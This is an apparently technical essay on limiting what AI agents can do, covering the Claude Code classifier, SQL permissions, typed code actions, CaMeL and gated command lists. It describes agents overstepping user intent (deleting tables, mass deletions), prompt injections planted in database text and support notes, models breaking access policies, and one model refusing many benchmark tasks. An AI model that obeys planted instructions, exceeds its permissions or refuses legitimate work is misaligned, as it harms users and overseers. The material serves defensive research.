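A model that checks commands can also be wrong about what the user agreed to. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier assesses shell commands and other actions that the fixed rules do not settle. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls that were harmless, and missed 17 percent of a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Better parsing would not have helped, because the command does not show whether the user consented.

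### What reading the text can achieve

The practical case for these checkers is strong. A check takes a few milliseconds or less and requires no changes to the shell, the installed programs or the model's behavior. The checks are also easy to audit. In OpenAI's Codex, a rule can include examples that should and should not match, which Codex tests when it loads the rule. GitHub requires at least fifteen tests of its parser, and CARE records the evidence behind each decision.

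A text check can also make distinctions that an operating-system sandbox may miss. For example, if an agent may connect to GitHub, a limit on network destinations can't allow it to view a proposed change but block it from closing one. A text check can tell the two commands apart by their wording, and it can explain a refusal before the command runs.

The objection is that most of this checking is still heuristic, as the vendors admit. It is much stronger for some parts of the job than for others. A checker can split a chain of plain words into argument vectors exactly, but it has to guess what a program will do with those arguments, and a better shell parser cannot remove that guesswork.

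A developer could therefore use text checking mainly for commands in the small language, which the checker can parse exactly. The checker would derive the argument vectors and compare them with a short allowlist of programs whose options someone has studied. If the application then started the programs from those same vectors, as in the parse-once design for tool calls, bash could not interpret the line differently. Scripts outside the small language could still run in a sandbox or with a person's approval, which is close to how OpenAI deploys Codex.

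## SQL: fixed templates, free queries and limited database roles

Web developers faced dangerous command text long before agents existed, because their applications built database queries by joining strings. They found a complete solution for queries whose structure a programmer knows in advance, but it doesn't cover an agent that writes its own SQL. However, a database, unlike a shell, can check detailed permissions itself once it has identified what a query refers to.

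### From query text to rows

Suppose the valve plant keeps a table of inspections, and somebody wants to know which valves Ana has inspected:

`SELECT valve FROM inspections WHERE inspector = 'Ana'`

PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, handles this line in stages. Its parser builds a tree with branches for the column to return, the table to read, and a condition that compares a column with a constant. The next stage looks up the names in the catalogue, the database's record of its tables, columns and functions. A planner then chooses a method, such as reading the whole table or using an index, and an executor carries out the plan.

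The planner should affect only a query's speed, but it can also affect the result if the query doesn't fully specify it. When a query asks for ten rows without giving an order, PostgreSQL may return different rows after the plan changes. Specifying an order without ties removes this source of interpretation.

### Fixing the tree before the value arrives

If an application pastes names into the query text, an inspector's name such as O'Brien can break the query, because an apostrophe ends a text constant in SQL. Escaping the apostrophe by doubling it solves this, but the programmer has to remember to do it everywhere. It also doesn't help with numbers, which have no quotation marks around them, as Su and Wassermann (2006) point out in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*.

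With a parameterised query, the application first sends a template with a gap in it:

`SELECT valve FROM inspections WHERE inspector = $1`

The database parses the template and looks up its table and column names while `$1` is still empty. The application sends `O'Brien` separately, and the database uses those seven characters as the value of `$1` without parsing them as SQL. No value can add a branch to the parse tree, so the programmer no longer needs to escape anything. The planner may choose a different method for a common name than for a rare one, but the query's meaning is already fixed.

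Only values can be parameters. A table name or sort direction is part of the query's parse tree, so the application has to choose it from a fixed list. Some client libraries imitate parameters by escaping the values and pasting them into the query text, so the database still parses them.

### Injection as a change in the parse tree

Su and Wassermann based their formal definition of injection on the same idea. They describe a web application as a function that joins a programmer's constant strings with filtered user inputs. The developer chooses a set U of grammar symbols that an input may form, such as "number" or "text constant". An input is acceptable only if it is a complete unit of a permitted kind, meaning that the query's parse tree has a node, labelled with a symbol from U, whose leaves are exactly that input. A query counts as an attack if it parses but contains an unacceptable input.

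Su and Wassermann's tool, SQLCheck, marks the beginning and end of each input and keeps the marks in place while the application builds the query. It then parses the query with an extended grammar in which marks may surround only symbols from U, and blocks the query if parsing fails. In tests on real web applications, SQLCheck made no errors and took about 3 milliseconds per query.

Poll calls such checking a negative security model because it tries to identify unsafe queries and stop them at run time. He prefers parameterised queries, which prevent unsafe queries in advance. That preference is sound, since parameters also remove the need to track inputs through a program. But the label "negative" doesn't quite fit SQLCheck, whose extended grammar lists what an input may be.

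In this definition, Su and Wassermann assume that the constant strings express the programmer's intentions. If a programmer mistakenly writes a query that deletes a needed table, they do not count the query as an attack.

### When the model writes the whole query

When an agent has a general SQL tool, the entire query is a single input with no constant strings around it, so the input spans the whole parse tree. Every query that parses is then acceptable if U includes the symbol for a complete SQL statement, and none is if U includes only smaller units. The agent can still use parameters to avoid mistakes with apostrophes, but they don't restrict a query whose template the agent also wrote.

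Hostile text can also influence a query through the data an agent reads. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) describes an agent that reads a malicious product description from a database and then deletes a table. According to the paper, this is harder to address than SQL injection, partly because language models don't clearly separate code from data. The resulting query is ordinary SQL, so its parse tree doesn't show what prompted it.

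Developers can tell the model which data it may use, but models don't follow such rules reliably. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, added user roles to three existing benchmarks, giving 21,502 combinations of a question and a role across 53 databases. Each prompt listed the tables, columns and operations that the role permitted. The model had to answer with a permitted query or refuse. These are the shares of cases in which models from 2025 broke the policy:

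| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.61% | 10.49% | 17.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.89% | 7.70% | 13.28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.11% | 8.82% | 26.82% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.68% | 65.10% | 82.03% |

These rates overstate how much data would leak. In nearly two thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD, the query used only permitted columns, but the model should have refused because the question required forbidden ones. Hiding the forbidden columns from GPT-5-mini raised its violation rate from 12.68 to 26.77 percent, and it guessed the names of existing forbidden columns about twice as often. Fei and Yang want enforcement to remain deterministic and inside the database.

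In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), Klisura, Khoury and colleagues used one model call to write the query and a second to check it against the user's permissions. For GPT-4o-mini without examples in the prompt, this raised the F1 score for refusals on Spider from 0.797 to 0.877. But the second call also interprets the query, and it can be wrong.

### Stored procedures and views

A developer can bring back fixed templates by storing them in the database. A stored procedure is a named piece of code that the database runs on request, so the model might propose only `CALL record_inspection(3, 'Ana')`. If the agent's role can run only a few such procedures, its action language is again a short list of commands with typed values. The database still interprets the procedure's body, but a developer wrote it beforehand. Poll adds that the procedures themselves must be safe. A procedure that joins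 its arguments into new query text allows injection again, which the developer can fix by using parameters inside the procedure too.

A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. The plant could define a view that shows valves and dates but no names, and let the agent read the view but not the table behind it. The model can then write any query over those two columns. Before planning a query, the database replaces the view's name with its definition, which determines which data the query can read. A checker that reads only the query text cannot tell which tables the view draws on.

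### A safe subset with its own parser

Sassaman and colleagues recommend a method by Hansen and Patterson, who define a safe subset of SQL for each application and generate a parser for it. They expect the subset to be very simple for any one application, and say that this gives complete protection from SQL injection. For an agent, however, the protection depends on how well the subset is chosen, because the model may write any query in it.

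The database will also parse the accepted text again with its own, much larger grammar, and may interpret it differently from the checker. An application can reduce this risk by generating new SQL from the checked tree, always in the same form, instead of forwarding the model's text.

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) presents PCC-SQL, a system that restricts which columns a language model can name as it writes a query. The model produces text piece by piece, scoring every possible next piece. PCC-SQL tracks the position in the query and, wherever a column name belongs, sets the scores of forbidden columns to minus infinity so the model cannot choose them. Which columns are forbidden depends on the position. For example, a salary column may be allowed inside an average but not as a column of the result.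 If no column is allowed, PCC-SQL refuses.

They tested it on 1,034 questions from Spider, with policies that they had generated by rule. The results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, were:

| Method | Output broke the policy | Output was permitted and ran |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 30.66% | 50.10% |
| Up to three retries after a violation | 0.39% | 50.19% |
| Second call as verifier | 12.96% | 28.05% |
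| Undo and rewrite during generation | 2.32% | 55.80% |
| PCC-SQL | 0.00% | 88.69% |

The zero follows from the design, so the high number of usable queries PCC-SQL produced is more informative. With a larger Qwen model, PCC-SQL returned a permitted, working query for 83.33 percent of the questions that the policy allowed, but only 48.2 percent gave the correct result. The method also needs access to the model's scores, which commercial providers may not offer, and it excludes several common SQL constructions.

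A rule about columns can also fail to protect salaries, because an average over a single person's row is that person's salary. To prevent this, a checker has to count how many people contributed to each result, and that number depends on the data.

### Checks on the parsed query

A more common kind of checker parses the finished query and lists the permissions it needs. Fei and Yang do this with a parsing library to label their benchmark. The query about Ana needs two permissions:

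`Perm(q) = {(inspections, valve, SELECT), (inspections, inspector, SELECT)}`

The checker allows q if the role's policy contains every element of Perm(q). This check is exact as long as the checker parses the query as the database does and resolves each name correctly. Since SQL has many dialects, the database's own parser is safer than a general one.

Even the same tree can have different effects in different systems. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran a script that opened a transaction (a group of statements that a user can normally cancel together), deleted a table and then cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB did not, because they make such a deletion permanent immediately.

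Another approach makes the check part of the query. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) presents Passant, a program that rewrites each query so that the database also checks a policy against the rows behind each result. For instance, a policy can require every row of a report to combine receipts from more than K different users, which would close the gap with averages. Passant adds a count of users to the query and removes the rows that fail. It has to parse the query correctly to do this, but the database then runs the query and the check together.

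On a standard set of queries, the rewriting added almost no time on average in any of five database systems. In a separate test on 1,000 updates, 30 percent of which were forbidden, Passant and GPT-5.2 both made every decision correctly, but Passant was about a hundred times faster.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other tools by treating each tool call as a row to insert into a table. If a policy rejects the row, the agent receives the reason and can write an SQL statement that derives a new row from approved data. Across four benchmarks, this reduced attack success rates from 30–74 percent to 0.2–14 percent.

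### Does recursion make validation hopeless?

Recursion made it impossible to tell in general whether an SQL query will finish, but not, as Sassaman and colleagues claim, to recognize a valid one. This recursive query counts from 1 to 5:

```
WITH RECURSIVE n(i) AS (
  SELECT 1
  UNION ALL
  SELECT i + 1 FROM n WHERE i < 5
)
SELECT i FROM n;
```

PostgreSQL starts with the number 1 and applies the second `SELECT` to the newest row until that `SELECT` returns no rows. The parse tree is small, and PostgreSQL builds it without running the query. The grammar rule for recursion is context-free. A checker can therefore parse recursive queries like any others, or reject every tree that contains `WITH RECURSIVE`.

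Without recursion, a query made of standard SQL operations on finite tables always finishes, though it may take a very long time. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no method can decide whether an arbitrary formula of first-order logic is true in some finite structure. Basic SQL can express such formulas, so no checker can decide for every query whether some possible contents of the tables would make it return a row. Prediction can therefore fail even without recursion, contrary to what the LangSec argument suggests.

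Many useful questions about a query are still easy to answer. A checker can find out which tables and columns the query names, and the database can limit its running time and output. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that returns at most 50 rows by default. The simplest way to learn a query's result on the current data is to run it, which is harmless if the query only reads.

### What "read-only" means

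A `SELECT` query in PostgreSQL can write data, because it can call functions that write. For example, `SELECT log_visit('Ana')` adds a row to a table if a developer has written `log_visit` to do so. The query's parse tree shows only the function call, because the function's code is in the database.

The system in *AgentNLQ* (2026) blocks a list of statement types, including insert, update, delete and drop. Such a list stops ordinary mistakes but doesn't restrict what functions called by a query can do. The system in *SQL Query Engine* instead opens its connection in read-only mode, so PostgreSQL rejects changes to ordinary tables, even from within a function.

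A role without write permission is a firmer limit than read-only mode, which is a connection setting. But such a role may still be able to write through functions, because PostgreSQL lets every role run newly created functions by default, and a function's author can have it run with the owner's permissions instead of the caller's. Some functions also have effects outside the tables, such as sending a message. An administrator therefore has to grant the agent's role access to selected tables or views, and withdraw the general permission to run functions that write or reach outside the database.

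Database roles have an important advantage over an external checker because they don't need a second parser that could disagree with the database's own. PostgreSQL checks permissions on the tables it has already looked up and then executes that same query. This is close to Anderson's reference monitor, although PostgreSQL has more than a million lines of code, far too many for the complete analysis he wanted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that SQL needs less sandboxing than a general language like Python, partly because databases can define access rights.

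### What limited roles prevented

A database role prevents only the operations it lacks permission for. Kaya and colleagues, who develop a database tool, gave small open models routine jobs, such as freeing disk space or cleaning up test data, that contained hazards. They compared each database's default account with a limited role based on the vendor's advice, running 432 trials of each on most systems.

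On PostgreSQL, the limited role reduced the share of trials with a permanent loss of protected rows from 13.7 to 5.1 percent, mostly by preventing agents from deleting a backup copy. When the researchers later counted only original records, the share of trials with losses was 4.9 percent with both the default account and the limited role. The role could not drop a table or empty it with TRUNCATE, but it could delete and update rows, as many applications must, so an agent could still empty a table by deleting all its rows. In 11 of the 21 trials in which the default account lost original records, the agent had followed an instruction planted in a support note. On Valkey, a simpler database, most losses came from commands that erase everything at once. The limited role blocked those commands, and the share of trials that lost original records fell from 11.1 percent to zero.

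Larger models might make fewer mistakes, but they would have the same permissions. In a separate test that used scripted mistakes instead of a model, the limited roles stopped all 12 deletions of tables and other objects, but only 3 of 12 mass deletions of data and none of the 6 updates that changed every row of a table. A list of forbidden patterns stopped 6 of the 12 mass deletions and all 18 other mistakes, but the researchers had written the list and the mistakes together.

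Ordinary table permissions specify an operation and the tables or columns it applies to, but not how many rows it may change. A role allowed to update orders can update one or all of them. If an agent should cancel only one order at a time, the developer can withhold the update permission and provide a stored procedure that takes a single order number.

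## Program code as the action language

Stored procedures suit jobs that a developer has foreseen. For other jobs, a developer can let the model write a short program and have an interpreter run it. Suppose the valve plant's manager wants an inspection for every valve that nobody has checked for a year. The model might propose this:

```
for v in list_valves():
    if days_since_inspection(v) > 365:
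        order_inspection(v)
```

With single tool calls, the model would have to request the list, look up each of the eight valves, process the results and then place the orders. With the program, the model makes only one proposal, because the loop repeats the steps and passes each tool's output straight to the next tool. The intermediate results never enter the model's context, the text it processes at every turn.

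### Code against single tool calls

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early case for code in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically required several tools. The best model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent with Python, 53.7 percent with plain-text commands and 52.4 percent with JSON calls. It also needed about two fewer turns per task with Python. No open model solved more than 16 percent in any format.

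Those models are long obsolete, but newer comparisons mostly agree. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 models on 309 tasks, and 11 were at least as accurate with code as with JSON calls. Two GPT-5.6 models gained 10.6 points each. GPT-4o fell from 81.9 to 55.0 percent because it wrote the escape code for a line break instead of an actual line break, which caused syntax errors in its longer scripts. The tools only recorded their arguments, so the test measured whether models chose the right calls, not whether their programs could handle real results.

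Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, did test that, with 42 simulated tools and a check of the final state after each of 119 tasks. The success rates were:

| Model | Single calls | Code | Code, without descriptions of return values | Tokens saved by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 90% |

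Gemma's small gain from code is within the margin of error. Part of the reduction in tokens (the pieces of text that models process) came from letting the model search for tools instead of listing all of them in every prompt. The fourth column shows a drawback of code. The model has to write a program to handle results it hasn't seen yet, so two of the three models did much worse when they weren't told the format of the results.

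For strong coding agents, the benefit of acting through code seems to be mainly lower cost. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced all the tools of Claude Code and Codex with one that runs code. Pass rates changed by less than three percentage points. Compared with the cheapest alternative, costs on computation tasks fell by 24.6 percent for Claude Code and 6.7 percent for Codex. On repairs to existing software, costs fell by 19.9 percent for Codex but rose by 14.4 percent for Claude Code, which had to write a script for every edit. The 6.7 percent fall and the 14.4 percent rise were not statistically significant.

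### What the code can reach

A dumb actuator such as the valve unit maps each command to one fixed operation, whereas a general-purpose interpreter such as Python's can carry out any sequence of operations in response to one command. Data that the program reads as it runs can also change the sequence. By Rice's theorem, no checker can predict the behaviour of every such program.

But the theorem doesn't cover properties that all programs in a language share. If the language has no operation that deletes files, no program in it can delete files, so the checker doesn't have to check for deletions. The language's loops and arithmetic don't need to be restricted. A developer can therefore guarantee a lot about code without analysing what it computes, by choosing which operations it can use.

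The difficulty is closing every other route to the forbidden operations. Ordinary Python programs can import a large library and inspect the environment they run in. Allowing one very powerful operation can also undo the other restrictions. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that when an agent's code starts an external program, their language's guarantee is only as strong as the list of permitted programs.

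### Language-based agent control

Zhou and colleagues, who posed the choice between controllable tools and expressive interpreters, want to avoid it by having agents write in a language whose type system restricts effects. Their implementation, ELBA, uses Haskell and works as follows:

1. The developer writes the application in Haskell and, where it needs the model, calls a function named `agent`. The call supplies a prompt and the definitions that the model may use. The surrounding code determines what type the result must have.
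2. ELBA sends the prompt, the definitions and the expected type to the model, which writes a Haskell program.
3. The type checker compares the program with the expected type. If they don't match, ELBA returns the error message to the model, which tries again.
4. If they match, the Haskell interpreter runs the program and returns its result to the application.

In most languages, a type describes data, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In Haskell, it also describes effects. A program of type `Int` can only compute a whole number. If it also read a file, its type would include `IO`, the label for general input and output, and the checker would reject it as an `Int`.

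The main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies. Every entry it writes must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, because language models sometimes invent references. Slightly simplified, the developer's library offers three operations:

```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
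```

Each line gives a name, the input and the result. The search turns text into a list of DOIs, which are standard identifiers for publications. The second operation fetches the entry for a DOI, and the third adds an entry to the file. `BibIO` is an effect type that the developer defined for these operations, and the empty brackets mean that the last one returns nothing. The model has to write a program of type `BibIO ()`, for instance:

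```
do hits <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   bib  <- dblpFetchBib (head hits)
   appendToBibFile bib
```

The checker goes through the program line by line. `hits` is a list of DOIs, so its first element, `head hits`, is a DOI, which `dblpFetchBib` accepts. The result `bib` is a `Trusted Bib`, which `appendToBibFile` accepts. All three effects are `BibIO`, so the program has the required type.

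Suppose the model makes up an entry and passes the text to `appendToBibFile`. The program fails the type check because the text is a `String`, not a `Trusted Bib`. The model can't convert one into the other because the library doesn't export the code that creates `Trusted` values. Only `dblpFetchBib` provides them. If the model instead uses Haskell's general `writeFile`, the program fails because `writeFile` has the effect `IO`, which isn't allowed inside a `BibIO` program. The checker rejects both programs without examining the contents of the invented entry.

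Between these operations, the model may perform any computation, such as sorting the results by year. With fixed tools, the developer could stop the model from inventing content by combining fetching and writing in a single tool, but the model would then have to read the entries one by one to find the earliest.

The types do not guarantee that the program is correct. It can pick an irrelevant paper, and it crashes if the search finds nothing, because an empty list has no first element.

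A program can also call `agent` again and include its results in the new prompt, so the model receives data before generating the next step. A call inside a `BibIO` program must produce a `BibIO` program. The outer program may set a stricter type for the inner one but not a looser one.

In a test on 100 topics, ELBA produced 925 citations with no wrong author, year or DOI, largely because of its design. An ordinary agent with a web search tool got only 19 of 1,002 wrong, but it used about four times as many model calls.

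### The guarantee and its assumptions

Zhou and colleagues prove a general result about such systems. Let traces(e) be the set of all sequences of tool calls with visible effects that a program e can produce. A type t guarantees a property P if every program of that type has it:

`e has type t  ⇒  P(traces(e))`

For `BibIO ()`, P is the property that everything written to disk came from DBLP. The theorem states that whatever a type guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain agent calls, provided the generated code passes the type check before it runs.

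The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that gets a program from the model, checks its type and runs it. Any agent calls in that program are replaced in the same way. This process ends because every call has a limit on how deeply further calls can nest. The result is an ordinary program with the same type and the same traces, so P already holds for it.

The theorem thus transfers the host language's guarantees to the agent, along with any gaps in them. Haskell has a few functions that hide effects from the type checker, but ELBA can rule them out with Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language. The library also has to be correct, because every program would still pass the check if `dblpFetchBib` returned entries from elsewhere. The whole application has to be in the host language, since the types can't restrict a separate script that writes to the same file.

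Traces leave out time and memory, so a program of type `Int` may run forever. Zhou and colleagues suggest richer types that could limit resource use or ensure that programs stop.

Some policies also need checks at run time. In another ELBA library, a program can open a file only through a `Path` value, which stands for permission to use a particular folder. When the program narrows the path to a file, the library follows any symbolic links and rejects the path if it leads outside the folder. The type checker can't do this in advance, because where a link points depends on the machine's state.

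### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, puts the checks into the interpreter instead. It defends against prompt injection, in which hostile text in an email or web page gets an agent to do something its user didn't ask for. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no data from them. It writes a Python program for the whole job.
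2. A custom interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and which other values it depends on.
3. Where the program needs to make sense of outside text, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the origins of the arguments against a security policy.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. The planning model writes a program that reads the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result. A hostile sentence in the notes may distort the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. The policy can also block the email if the colleague isn't allowed to see the notes.

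If the program contains branches, outside data may still determine which one runs, but it cannot add actions that were not already planned.

The interpreter performs the checks itself, so they use the same parse of the program as the one that runs. But it sometimes misses indirect dependence on untrusted data, which arises when an untrusted condition determines whether the program assigns a value. Better dependency tracking would fix this. In systems with several agents, text that one agent treats as untrusted data can reach another as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues address this by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

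CaMeL already uses a restricted version of Python in which, according to Odersky and colleagues, agents can't define their own functions or use recursion. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexible types and its error handling still make programs hard to analyse in advance, and proposes a smaller language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data they read. Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL on its Slack section, which has 21 tasks and 105 combinations of a task and an attack. They phrased the attacks in three ways, for 315 attacked runs in all. The table gives the number of tasks completed:

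| Model | System | With policies, no attack (of 21) | With policies, attacked (of 315) | Without policies, no attack (of 21) | Without policies, attacked (of 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | ELBA | 10 | 153 | 18 | 264 |
| | CaMeL | 5 | 69 | 15 | 211 |
| Opus 4.8 | ELBA | 9 | 141 | 16 | 275 |
| | CaMeL | 6 | 89 | 16 | 242 |
| GPT 5.4 | ELBA | 10 | 148 | 16 | 243 |
| | CaMeL | 5 | 74 | 17 | 248 |
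| Sonnet 5 | ELBA | 8 | 129 | 14 | 235 |
| | CaMeL | 4 | 71 | 13 | 169 |

With policies enforced, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL but took about three times as long. ELBA's designers ran the comparison. The two systems also enforce different policies, so the gap doesn't come from the languages alone. Without policies or attacks, the differences are within the margin of error.

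None of the attacks succeeded in any setting, even without policies, so this test can't show what the policies add to security. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a harsher test on ELBA, forcing its subagents to follow the planted instructions. ELBA stopped all 735 attempts for each model with policies, compared with between 425 and 621 without them. The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed from 67–76 percent to 40–48 percent.

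### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL's results vary widely with the model. In its published AgentDojo figures, which Odersky and colleagues reprint, o4-mini-high completed between 62.5 and 81.4 percent of tasks in each of the four sections. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about half in three sections but 1.4 percent in travel. One attack in 963 succeeded against o4-mini-high and none against Gemini.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's cost without any security policies on two benchmarks for teams of agents. One is their own extension of AgentDojo, and the other, AssetOpsBench, covers industrial maintenance. These are the shares of harmless tasks completed:

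| Model | Extended AgentDojo, no CaMeL | Extended AgentDojo, CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 20.5% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, possibly because it recognised a security benchmark, and its first two figures exclude those tasks. Stronger models generally lose less, but not always.

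Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before it saw any data. If a result showed that the job needed another step, the agent couldn't add one. Tests by designers of rival systems fit this explanation. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed nothing in three groups of tasks where the planner couldn't write out the whole flow of data beforehand.

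Typed code on its own has much smaller drawbacks. Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, a system in which agents write Scala, whose types can track which files or network connections code can use. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with typed code than with ordinary tool calls, and at most 7.93 percent of the programs needed another attempt after a compiler error. On software repairs, the one model they tested solved 41.7 percent of the problems with typed code and 43.3 percent without it.

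TACIT can also let an agent work with confidential data without revealing it. It wraps a confidential document in a `Classified` type. The agent may apply only functions without side effects to the contents, and the result stays wrapped. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output. Without the wrapper, the figures were 98.5 and 91.6 percent of trials.

Restricting the language therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly when the agent can still look at results and write more code. Performance drops more when the agent plans everything in advance or when policies also forbid harmless actions.

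### Starlark and eBPF

Some languages restrict the computation itself as well as its effects. Bazel, Google's tool for building software, uses one called Starlark. VirtusLab's *0.3 Starlark Syntax Basics* says that Bazel originally ran its build files in a Python interpreter. Google replaced the interpreter after problems with speed and maintenance, and converted hundreds of thousands of files in 2017.

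Starlark looks like Python, and according to Bazel's *Starlark Language*, ordinary Python tools can parse it. A model that knows Python could probably write it with little instruction. But Bazel's current documentation rules out recursion and changes to global variables. Starlark programs also always go through a collection in the same order, can't use `while` loops, and can't access files, the network or the clock. Johnston (2016) asked about the recursion ban in *Why is recursion not allowed in skylark?*, which uses the language's earlier name, and Jon Brandvein replied that the ban keeps code from becoming too complicated and requiring too much computation. For the same reason, a `for` loop goes through a copy of its list, so a program can't keep the loop running by adding to the list.

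As a result, every Starlark program stops and gives the same result for the same input, and nobody has to analyse the program to know this. A program may still run for a very long time, but running it is harmless because it changes nothing outside itself. This depends on the application's developer, who may add functions to the language, according to the Go version's definition of Starlark. A function that sends email, for example, would let programs affect the outside world again.

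Programmers cannot write searches of unknown length, use exceptions or walk through nested data in the usual way. These limits matter little in build files, but an agent that has to repeat a request until it succeeds would need a special function to do so.

eBPF goes further, because its programs run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the machine. Before a program runs, a verifier has to prove it safe. *eBPF verifier*, a page of the kernel's documentation, describes two steps. The verifier first looks for loops and for instructions that the program can never reach. Linux originally forbade all loops and later allowed those with a provable limit. The verifier then follows every possible path through the program and simulates each instruction, recording what kind of value each register (a small storage cell in the processor) holds. If a register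 contains a memory address, a copy of it is an address too. But the sum of two addresses is just a number, and the verifier refuses any program that uses it as an address.

The drawback is that the verifier rejects some safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers made only to get safe programs accepted. In 27 of them, the program had exceeded the verifier's complexity limits, and the developers split or simplified it. The developers of one program, BMC, had to divide it into seven. In a test in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026), the standard verifier still rejected five safe programs because of operations on branches that could never run, while an improved version accepted all five.

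The error message identifies the instruction where the proof failed, but the program may have lost the necessary information much earlier, so repairs can be hard. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example in which the source code was correct but the compiler's translation caused the rejection. An agent that rewrites its program after each rejection would have the same difficulty. Type errors in ELBA are apparently easier to act on, since its agents needed only 0.13 retries per run on average.

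| Language | What it forbids | What holds before a program runs | What programmers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell in ELBA | Effects outside the expected type | The program can use only the permitted operations, on values of the right types | Direct access to files and the network |
| Starlark | Recursion, `while` loops, outside access | The program stops and always gives the same result | Open-ended searches, exceptions |
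| eBPF | Unbounded loops, unsafe use of memory | The program stops and stays within its memory | Large programs and some safe ones |

### The type checker as an interpreter

Language-based control moves interpretation from the executor to the type checker, which must interpret each program before accepting it. But the type checker applies the same rules to every proposal, and its decision doesn't depend on the machine's files, a guess about what the user wanted or a language model's output. The developer defines `Trusted` before the agent starts, and no program can change that definition.

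Checking a program also needn't add a second interpretation of it. In TACIT, the same compiler checks the program and produces the code that runs, so the checker and the executor can't parse the text differently.

It is harder to argue that the checker is small. The part a developer must write and review can be small. TACIT's reusable library has about 1,000 lines, and the interfaces for each customer service domain add a few hundred more. But the compiler and the software that runs its output are much larger, and a bug in either could break the guarantee. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely, and a modern Haskell or Scala compiler does not meet that standard.

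## Small action languages with a fixed list of commands

A compiler has to be large because the model may write any program in the compiler's language. If the model can only choose a command from a fixed list and fill in its parameters, the checker can be much smaller. Bhattarai and Vu formally define such lists and call them finite action calculi.

### Propose, decide, execute

A finite action calculus has four parts:

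`F = (A, T, P, σ)`

A is a finite set of action types, T is a type system for their parameters, and P is a set of policy predicates, which are conditions that a proposed action either meets or fails. The authorization function σ takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". The context includes the user's identity, the scope of the session and the security labels on the data involved.

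For a valve controller, A could contain the single type SET. T would require a valve number and a percentage from 0 to 100, and P might contain the rule that valve 3 stays at or below 60 percent.

The model proposes an action in the calculus's own notation. A policy checker that contains no language model then evaluates σ. If the result is "allow", a trusted adapter, not the model, turns the action into a call on the real system.

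### The theorem on the command gate

Bhattarai and Vu call the component that evaluates σ the command gate. They state as a theorem that if σ is deterministic and involves no language model, and every action has to pass the gate, then no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action that is outside A or for which σ returns "deny".

The proof is short. Every action has to pass the gate before it runs, and the gate lets through only actions in A for which σ returns "allow". So any action that has run must be one of these, whatever the model wrote.

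Almost all the work is therefore in meeting the assumptions. A developer has to find every route by which the agent can affect the system, close those that bypass the gate, and write σ without mistakes. The proof doesn't use the fact that A is finite. Determinism matters mainly because a model could repeat a refused request until a gate that decided at random allowed it.

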